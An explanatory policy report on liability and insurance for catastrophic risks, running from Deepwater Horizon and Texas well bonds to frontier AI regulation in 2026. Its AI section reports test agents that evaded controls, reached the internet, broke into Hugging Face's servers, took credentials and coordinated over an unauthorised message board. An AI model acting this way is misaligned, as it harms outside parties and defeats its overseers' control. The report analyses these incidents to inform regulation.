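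BP could pay for the damage it caused and therefore had a great deal to lose. Running the rig cost roughly $1 million a day, so a day spent checking the cement that sealed the well would have paid for itself if it reduced the chance of the disaster by one in 65,000. A presidential commission concluded that better management by BP and its two main contractors would almost certainly have prevented the blowout, and that many of their riskier decisions had saved time and money. BP had also paid for earlier failures, including a Texas refinery explosion that killed 15 workers in 2005. Like managers at TEPCO and Boeing, BP's managers seem to have misjudged the risk rather than expected to avoid paying for an accident.

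### What the partners and contractors paid

BP owned 65% of the well. Its partners and contractors settled for much less than BP paid.

| Company | Role | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Anadarko | Owned 25% of the well | $4 billion to BP, $160 million in penalties |
| MOEX | Owned 10% of the well | $1.07 billion to BP, $90 million to governments |
| Transocean | Owned and ran the rig | $1.4 billion to the federal government, $212 million to claimants |
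| Halliburton | Cemented the well | $1.1 billion to claimants |
| Cameron | Made the valve that should have sealed the well | $250 million to BP |

Anadarko's proportional share, a quarter of BP's bill, would have been about $16 billion, and it paid roughly a quarter of that. Transocean asked the court to limit its liability to about $27 million under the 1851 limitation law, although its insurers had covered the sunken rig for $560 million. The judge refused. But BP had agreed in the drilling contract to bear the cost of pollution from the well, and the court enforced that promise for everything except penalties and punitive damages. Transocean, whose crew was on the rig, therefore had less at stake in a spill than BP, which had hired it.

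### A regulator that sold the leases

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties, and inspected the companies' rigs. The presidential commission found that raising revenue had come to dominate the agency's work and that its technical expertise had fallen behind the industry's. The agency's rules did not require the pressure test that the Deepwater Horizon's crew misread hours before the explosion. In 2009 the Interior Department levied $919,000 in penalties on offshore operators, about what it cost to run the Deepwater Horizon for a day.

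Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced in May 2010 that he would break up the agency. By October 2011 one bureau handled leasing, another enforced safety rules, and a separate office collected the revenue. The United States had made the same kind of split for nuclear power in 1974.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that reorganisation can do much, because people who manage rigs earn far more than federal engineers and an operator will always know its own well better than an inspector does. But the leak also exposed simpler gaps. For example, there was no rule about the pressure test, and a better regulator could have written one without matching BP's expertise.

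Congress left the cap in place. The House voted in July 2010 to abolish it, but the Senate never passed a bill. Advocates for small businesses objected that small drillers could not meet a much higher limit. The Interior Department has since raised the cap for inflation, to about $134 million in 2014 and $168 million in 2023. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, offshore drillers had to prove that they could pay a set amount, which was usually $35 million or less and never more than $150 million. If a small company had owned BP's well, victims would have depended on its remaining assets and up to $1 billion from the federal trust fund.

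### Texas makes its drillers post bonds

Texas had thousands of such companies on land. The typical operator there in the late 1990s had a few wells and little else. The smallest fifth earned less than $27,000 a year from oil and gas. When a well runs dry, its owner must plug it with cement so that oil, gas and brine can't leak into groundwater. Many owners went out of business instead, leaving "orphan" wells for the state to plug.

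In 2001 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 310, which extended the life of the Railroad Commission of Texas, the agency that regulates drilling in the state. Among many other provisions, the bill required nearly all operators to have a bond or similar guarantee. A bond is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, if the operator fails to clean up. The House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001) lists oil companies and consumer groups among the witnesses who supported the bill. Because they supported the bill as a whole, this doesn't show who wanted the bond requirement.

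Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects using its staggered start. From March 2002, each operator had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, in a month the Railroad Commission had assigned. By the end of August, about half the operators needed a bond, but all of them faced the same oil price. Operators with different renewal months were otherwise alike, so a firm that cut its output just as its bond fell due was probably reacting to the bond.

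Many small firms left the industry. The years below run from March to February.

| Operators by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

After allowing for oil prices and trends, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the share of firms leaving by five to seven percentage points, from a base of about 10%. The smallest 80% of firms produced about 5% less once they had bonds. Licence renewals in the years before and after had no measurable effect on output.

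Little of the oil stayed in the ground as a result. Among the smallest 60% of firms, about 13% of the better leases changed operators in 2002, compared with 4% in a normal year. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with cleaner records. Some high-cost wells shut down, but Boomhower argues that those wells may have been doing more harm than good, as Shavell's model predicts.

The environmental record improved sharply:

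- Firms leaving the industry had been orphaning about 16 wells a month, and this fell to about three. Measured per lease, the drop was 65%.
- Violations of the rules that protect water fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smaller firms.
- Blowouts, in which a well gushes out of control, fell by 69% for each active drilling rig.

The evidence for these improvements is weaker than the evidence on exit and output, because it comes from comparing the years before and after the law instead of firms with different renewal months. Boomhower also counts violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, though the first bonds were due nine months later. Firms may well have cleaned up early. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, insurers considered an operator's safety record when they set its premium. Compared with the trend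 in Louisiana, which had no similar change in its law, blowouts in Texas fell by 51% instead of 69%, which is still a large drop.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from insurers pricing risk. According to a 2003 analysis of a later bill by the Texas Legislature, some operators could avoid buying a bond until September 2004 by paying the state a fee of 12.5% of the bond's value, up from 3% before. A higher flat fee would drive out marginal firms whether or not they were careless. Boomhower acknowledges that the cost of arranging a bond can exclude firms that would have operated profitably and paid for their damage. Supporters of a 2003 bill to soften the rules argued that it would protect small oil businesses, according to the House Research Organization.

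### The wells that bonds did not plug

The bonds were also small. An operator with up to ten wells needed only a $25,000 bond, while plugging a typical well costs between $22,000 and $180,000. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reports that bonds covered one-sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015. Julie Range of Commission Shift, a group that monitors the Railroad Commission, told Oil and Gas Watch that the commission can't raise the amounts by itself because they are set by law.

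Inside Climate News describes the present backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells as a record. But figures from TIPRO (2023), an association of Texas oil producers, imply a backlog of nearly 18,000 in 2002, so the two may be counting differently. On TIPRO's figures, the backlog had roughly halved by 2016. It has grown since then, and about 150,000 more wells are inactive but still have owners who might disappear.

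Large companies can also sell their wells, and the cleanup liability, to smaller firms. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracked well transfers in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. A typical well changed hands every 13 years, and low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), a summary by Hausman's university, reports that transferred wells were five percentage points less likely to be plugged. Small buyers may simply run old wells more cheaply, and transferred wells kept producing about as much as others. But the pattern resembles the oil majors' retreat from tankers after 1990. A company that can pay has a reason to sell its worst liabilities to one that can't, and a bond of a few thousand dollars per well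 does little to prevent the sale.

Texas has begun to deal with this more directly through a 2025 law that requires owners to plug wells that have been inactive for 15 years. Enforcement starts in September 2027. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the state's oil and gas association welcomed the law.

### Leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, and an old tank can leak for months before anyone notices. In 1988 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required tank owners to show that they could cover at least $1 million in costs for each leak. According to a Cato Institute article, an owner could buy private insurance or join a state fund. The state funds generally charged the same whatever the condition of the tank, while private insurers charged more for old tanks that were likely to leak.

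Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, explain why approaches other than insurance work badly for small stations. A small station can escape a large fine by going bankrupt, and it can ignore a maintenance rule because officials can't watch every station. An insurer has to assess each customer anyway to set a price, and the owner must have insurance to stay in business.

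Michigan's public fund ran short of money in the 1990s, and the state's tank owners had to turn to private insurers, while neighbouring Illinois and Indiana kept their public funds. The economists compared the three states and found fewer leaks where private insurers had taken over. A companion study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009), estimates that the switch cut leaks by more than 20%, avoiding over 3,000 leaks in Michigan in eight years, worth more than $400 million.

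Owners whose premium depends on their record also have a reason not to report a leak, so some of the drop could reflect fewer reports rather than fewer leaks. But the researchers traced the improvement to owners closing or replacing leak-prone tanks before they failed, which is hard to fake. Private insurance may be less dependable at paying claims, because the interest in avoiding claims that makes an insurer a good judge of tanks can also make it slow to pay. In a 2014 paper the EPA described problems that state regulators had with tank insurance.

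This is the closest real counterpart to the earlier worked example of risk-based and flat premiums. In Texas, too, compulsory cover changed which firms operated and probably how carefully they did so. Both industries had thousands of operators and frequent, modest losses (each avoided tank leak saved about $130,000), so insurers had plenty of claims to learn from and could easily pay them. Insurers of deepwater drilling have neither advantage, because blowouts are rare and very costly.

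### A two-tier scheme for the largest spills

Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed a way to apply the same discipline to losses that nobody can fully insure. The leaseholder would be strictly liable for all direct losses from a spill, with no cap and no punitive damages. It could recover money from its contractors only as far as its contracts allowed. It would also have to meet two financial conditions.

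Under the proposal, a company would have to prove before drilling that it could pay a very large claim from its own assets, insurance and partners. The suggested amount for deepwater wells in the Gulf is $20 billion, the size of BP's fund. The company would also pay an annual tax equal to the harm it can be expected to cause beyond that amount. For example, if a well has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a spill costing more than $20 billion, and such a spill would cost $50 billion on average, the tax is 1/1000 × ($50 billion − $20 billion), or $30 million a year.

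Together, the two conditions make the driller bear the whole expected loss. In the example, society expects to lose $50 million a year from very large spills. The company would pay $20 million of that through its own liability and $30 million through the tax. If the tax fell along with the risk, a safeguard that halved the chance of a spill would save the company $25 million a year, the same amount it would save society.

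The main objection to the tax is that nobody knows the probability of such a spill. If it is one in 10,000, the tax should be $3 million, and if it is one in 100, the tax should be $300 million. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call their numbers purely illustrative and concede that the chances of extreme losses are hard to estimate because so few have occurred. They argue for relying on liability because regulators can't judge how safely a company drills, yet the same regulators would have to make that judgment to set the tax. Regulators might be able to estimate a rough average for all deepwater wells, but a tax based on that average would be the same for careful and careless drillers and, like a flat premium, would give neither a reason to improve.

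The $20 billion requirement would also exclude most small companies, leaving deepwater drilling to companies about as rich as BP, which could have met it in 2010. Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept this exclusion because they see no good reason to let a firm risk causing harm it could never repair.

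## Frontier AI in 2025 and 2026: incidents, market response and laws in force

Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed their tax soon after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Frontier AI has had no accident nearly as large. Probably the most serious so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without being told to. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing and running its own code. The break-in did little lasting harm. California had enacted a safety law for the most powerful models ten months earlier, so in this industry the rules came before any disaster.

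### What the agents reached

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well agents running on several of its models could attack software, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were not supposed to have internet access, and OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. Some of the test problems may have had no solution. Agents that were stuck on them reached the internet and looked for the answers, which they guessed might be on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models and data.

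OpenAI reports that between July 11 and 13 the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected login credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of private data. On July 19 agents also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. Hugging Face's investigators found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected. Hugging Face's costs were probably mostly for staff time, rebuilding systems and replacing credentials.

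Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, six days after the break-in ended. On July 20 its staff realised that the intruder was probably OpenAI's own.

### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the same kind of behaviour in the hacking test, but those on call advised against stopping it as unnecessary. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7, but the agents got out again the next day.

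The managers who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. As before the Three Mile Island accident, nobody was responsible for putting the facts together.

Other companies had this problem too. On July 30, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases at Anthropic and another incident at Meta. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The lawsuit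 lists incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack.

### How far this was from a catastrophe

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The July break-in was therefore the kind of event lawmakers had in mind, but nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

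The $1 billion figure is also well below what would make a large developer judgment-proof. A loss of that size is about nine days' sales for a company with $40 billion of annual revenue, and two years' sales for one with $500 million. Lawmakers chose a number that most people would agree is serious, but it doesn't show where damages stop deterring a particular firm.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and said it might be the last. It is hard to know how much weight to give these warnings. The agents were after test answers, and stealing a few datasets does far less harm than shutting down a hospital. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. But the model that did most of the damage was an internal one OpenAI never meant to release, so those safeguards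 did nothing to contain it. The incident is good evidence that agents can break into a well-defended company unprompted, but weak evidence about how often they would do serious harm.

### Customers and investors

There is little public sign that OpenAI lost customers over the break-in. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, and Axios reported in late September that it was close to $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and they may not have measured the same thing, because a 75% rise in about six weeks would be unusually fast. OpenAI also began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, between the two reports.

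Even accurate figures could not show what would have happened without the break-in. If it had cost OpenAI 5% of its sales, revenue would otherwise have been about $74 billion instead of $70 billion, and outsiders could not have detected the difference. Economists used share prices to study airline crashes, but they cannot do the same here because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when their incidents came to light.

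There are also good reasons to expect a weak reaction. The victim was not an OpenAI customer, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. A business that wanted to leave on principle would have found that Anthropic and Meta had also had incidents. Boeing's airline customers had a similar problem after the 737 MAX crashes.

### The companies' own pauses

The clearest consequences for the developers were self-imposed. By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the break-in. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

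Despite these measures, an agent in an OpenAI training run escaped again on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint says that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before a person stepped in. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

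A developer loses a great deal if it stops training while its rivals continue, so the pauses suggest that OpenAI took the danger seriously. It is less clear whether its managers feared a worse accident, lawsuits or new laws. State officials were already investigating by the time of the longer pauses. OpenAI can resume training whenever it is satisfied with its own safeguards, whereas after Three Mile Island the plant's owner, GPU, could not restart its undamaged reactor until the NRC agreed.

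### The investigations and California's lawsuit

State attorneys general acted first. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its controls had broken consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). On August 4 the attorneys general of 15 states told the company to preserve its records of the incident (Stan (2026), *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, David Sunday, joined them, and his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* warns that the consequences of unsafe releases can reach far beyond the developer. In September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

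California went further and sued on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major developer has found. Attorney General Rob Bonta, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, blames a culture inside OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety.

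The suit rests on public nuisance and unfair competition, both much older areas of law than SB 53. It also asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents once, the total across both entities would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a false statement reached, which could make the total far larger. The requested order to change OpenAI's practices is probably more important than the penalties, because it would let a judge supervise how the company tests its models.

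### Who asked for the laws

Unlike the Oil Pollution Act, SB 53 did not follow an accident. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while technology trade groups lobbied against it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying weakened the bill and that its liability provisions were removed before it passed.

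A California Assembly analysis of the July 2025 version of the bill describes yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give auditors time to prepare, and a catastrophe threshold of more than 100 casualties. By September, the audits had been removed and the threshold had fallen to 50, which made the law a little broader.

This history partly resembles 1957, when Congress acted on WASH-740, an estimate of the damage from a reactor disaster. But AI developers got no cap on their liability, and nobody had produced a comparable estimate with a dollar figure that insurers could argue about. Fear of huge losses explains why lawmakers wanted a law, but the mild form it took owes more to the industry's objections and to uncertainty about what to require. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by a group led by Scott Singer, argues for starting this way. Rules written too early may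 lock in bad policy, it says, while waiting leaves the public exposed, so the state should first make companies produce evidence. Developers would design their own safeguards, and officials would check their claims.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a scale only a few can afford. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers.

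New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same size thresholds. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the law covers any such model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, wherever the company is based. The state opened a registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1. They must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

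The European Union's AI Act covers models trained with about a tenth as much computation. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
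| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | – |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
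| Power to stop a model | None | None | The European Commission can require its withdrawal |

The Act itself requires European reports "without undue delay". The deadlines in the table come from a code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign.

The American fines are small. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the version in force from January cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. At $40 billion of revenue a year, OpenAI takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes. A European fine of 3% of that revenue would be $1.2 billion. Boeing's experience suggests that a power to stop production matters more than a fine, and only the European law contains anything like it.

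Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Unlike the California and New York laws, it requires independent audits of whether developers comply, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

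California enacted two more laws on AI auditing in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", which a California Assembly analysis describes as super-auditors that can judge whether a model does better than the legal minimum. The analysis lists AI safety groups among the bill's supporters and technology trade associations among its opponents. The two laws increase the supply of auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

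An audit is also limited by the standard it checks against. Developers write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor may confirm that a company has followed its framework without asking whether the framework is adequate. The Kemeny Commission had a similar worry about nuclear companies, even though an outside regulator had written their rules.

### Would the state laws have caught the July break-in?

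SB 53 has been in force throughout these incidents, so there is a little evidence about how it works. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. This includes a catastrophe, as well as any loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its inner workings, that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

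The July break-in injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, so only the part about deception could apply. The agents plainly got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could argue either way about whether they did so by deception and whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-in may therefore not be reportable, even though it alarmed OpenAI enough to stop training for weeks.

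On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to agents that were misusing an internal service. If that had counted as a critical incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, eight days before the agents escaped again. The shorter deadline would have left time to act, but New York's law was not yet in force, and a reporting deadline doesn't apply to events that the law leaves out. Aviation learned to collect reports of near misses for this reason.

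A report would also have needed to reach someone with some authority to act. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which cannot order a developer to stop a test. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from public-records requests, and the office will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. Confidentiality encourages candour, as in NASA's reporting system for pilots, but NASA also sends alerts to people who can fix the hazards.

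Some of the gap between the 27 public incidents and the 80 alleged ones may be events too minor to report. According to the state, the figure of 80 came from what OpenAI told investigators, whose legal powers did not come from SB 53's reporting rules.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By then at least three of the six companies had disclosed that their AI models had got into systems they shouldn't have reached.

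The accord is one page long. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to make a committee of independent directors responsible for the whole arrangement. One commitment, to make sure that the companies' models do not break into other systems, deals directly with the summer's events. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

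Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint an auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an invitation for the companies to police themselves.

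The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might one day become law. The accord is a little like the beginning of INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, because the companies now have reason to fear that one firm's accident will lead to rules for all of them. But it has no equivalent of INPO's plant visits and grades, and no regulator backs it with the power to close a company's operations, as the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

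### A licence, compulsory cover and an accident investigator

At the end of 2026 frontier AI has several of the tools that govern the older industries, though mostly in a weaker form.

| Tool | Older industries | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before operation | Reactors, airlines, airliners | None |
| Order to stop | Reactors, aircraft | European Union |
| Compulsory cover | Reactors, tankers, wells | None |
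| Accident reports | All of them | California and the EU; New York and Illinois from January |
| Outside inspection or audit | Reactors, aircraft | Illinois from January |
| Independent accident investigator | Airlines | None |

New York can act against a company that fails to register, but it can't refuse a registration as it could refuse an application for a licence. A licence modelled on aircraft certification would also have missed the July break-in if it applied only when a model went on sale, because the model chiefly responsible was never for sale. The EU's power to withdraw models has the same limit, since the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A reactor operator needs permission before loading the fuel, and an equivalent rule for AI would have to cover training and internal tests. In November California's government proposed a power to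 order emergency shutdowns and state safety standards for every stage from training onwards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but neither is law yet.

None of these laws requires a developer to carry insurance or prove that it could pay for an accident. A company with $501 million in revenue and few other assets could train one of the largest models in the world under the same rules as Google. If the model did $5 billion of damage, courts would decide who owed what, with no cap on the developer's liability, although Illinois lawmakers have considered shielding developers from liability. Drilling in Texas was in roughly the same position before 2001, with unlimited liability in principle and no check on whether anybody could pay.

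OpenAI let outsiders examine the July break-in. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent a total of six days at its offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that they found about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used an unauthorised message board. According to the METR report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report notes. OpenAI was far more open than the law required, and the public learned things from the report that it would not otherwise have known.

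But OpenAI decided what the investigators would look at. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI restricted them to the period from July 7 to 13, while the version on Redwood Research's website gives a start date of June 26. Both periods exclude the first warnings, which came in May. Similarly, an investigation of the Grand Canyon collision that covered only events from the morning of the crash onward would have revealed little about air traffic control.

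METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators would need, including the ability to run the models themselves, complete records of what the agents did, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for earlier cases. The NTSB can demand the equivalent after an air crash, but nobody has a legal right to such evidence after an AI incident except through a lawsuit or a subpoena. In November, members of both parties in the House formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI failures for Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The caucus will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community.

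## Proposals to apply these rules to AI, and the objections

No law in force requires AI developers to carry insurance or obtain a licence, but scholars, companies and members of Congress have proposed versions of both. Some proposals would make developers pay a larger share of an accident's costs. Others would have officials or auditors check models, or let the government stop them. Most of the proposals borrow from nuclear power, aviation or banking, so it is fair to judge them by the history of the older industries.

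### Compulsory insurance with a cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, by the independent researcher Cristian Trout, adapts the Price-Anderson Act to AI. Trout's rules would cover "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the size of the damage, the kind of technical failure, or whether the event hit critical infrastructure. The developer alone would be liable, even without fault, and would have to carry insurance, but the law would cap its liability. Trout suggests that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers scale back their work without making them more careful.

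He also argues for compulsory insurance even for developers that could pay for the harm they cause. The companies that get furthest ahead are probably the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for a risk that their managers don't believe in. This may matter more than the judgment-proof problem, since managers at TEPCO, Boeing and BP all seem to have misjudged a risk rather than expected to avoid paying for the damage. But it works only if the insurer's estimate is better than the managers', and Japan's private insurers declined to cover earthquake damage to reactors.

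The Price-Anderson Act protects a reactor's manufacturer even when the design is at fault. Trout would direct AI claims to the company that built the model, which he thinks can prevent the harm most cheaply. That is an improvement when the fault is in the model, but it fits less well when a careless customer is to blame, such as a bank that lets an agent move money unsupervised. The bank would owe other people nothing for a catastrophe, so it would have less reason to supervise the agent.

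Trout expects insurers to act almost like regulators. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do this badly, and Trout accepts much of their case. Monitoring customers is expensive. An insurer that pays for safety research helps its competitors as much as itself, and its advice can annoy customers or expose it to lawsuits. Trout replies that these obstacles disappear when losses are rare and enormous, because insurers would have to pool their money, which leaves no competitors, and customers couldn't drop cover that the law requires.

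The American nuclear pool supports about half of Trout's reply, since it inspects plants closely but bases very little of their premiums on risk. The pool has no competitors, but that did not give it any large claims to learn from. The clearest evidence that compulsory insurance makes firms careful comes from Michigan's fuel tanks and Texas's oil wells, where losses were frequent and modest. For catastrophic AI risks, Abraham and Schwarcz are probably right about pricing, and Trout may be right about inspections.

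Insurers could feasibly cover about $20 billion, by the estimate used earlier. That is a tenth of the cap Trout mentions, so somebody else would have to cover the other $180 billion.

### Five developers and 95 reactors

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one AI developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the others should pay the remainder. He takes the idea from state guaranty funds, which collect money from healthy insurers to pay the customers of a failed one. Each developer's share would rise with its riskiness, as estimated by a formula that might include its computing power and its revenue from AI. Friedman hopes developers would then watch one another, share safety tools and perhaps set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* is Friedman's shorter version of the paper.

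One worry is that a developer will be less careful if its rivals will pay for its accidents. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals should owe nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. This would fix a weakness in the Price-Anderson Act, under which a utility that causes $5 billion of damage pays no more per reactor than any other owner. Under Friedman's rule, a developer worth $10 billion would pay the whole $5 billion itself.

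He hesitates to let such a developer fail, though, because it might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous rival. He would therefore allow exceptions and perhaps treat the other developers' payments as loans. Japan rescued TEPCO in much the same way, and the company's lenders lost nothing as a result.

A pool of AI developers would be larger than the nuclear pool but more fragile. The table compares American reactor owners' pledges with a hypothetical scheme in which five developers each pledge $20 billion.

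| | Reactors | AI developers (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pledges | 95 | 5 |
| Each pledge | $165.9 million | $20 billion |
| Total | $15.8 billion | $100 billion |
| Total if one pledge fails | $15.6 billion | $80 billion |
| Total if everyone can pay only half | $7.9 billion | $50 billion |

Some companies own several reactors, so one bankruptcy could cost the nuclear pool more than the table shows. In Friedman's scheme, the developer that caused the disaster has already run out of money, so the other four would have to fund the whole pool from the start.

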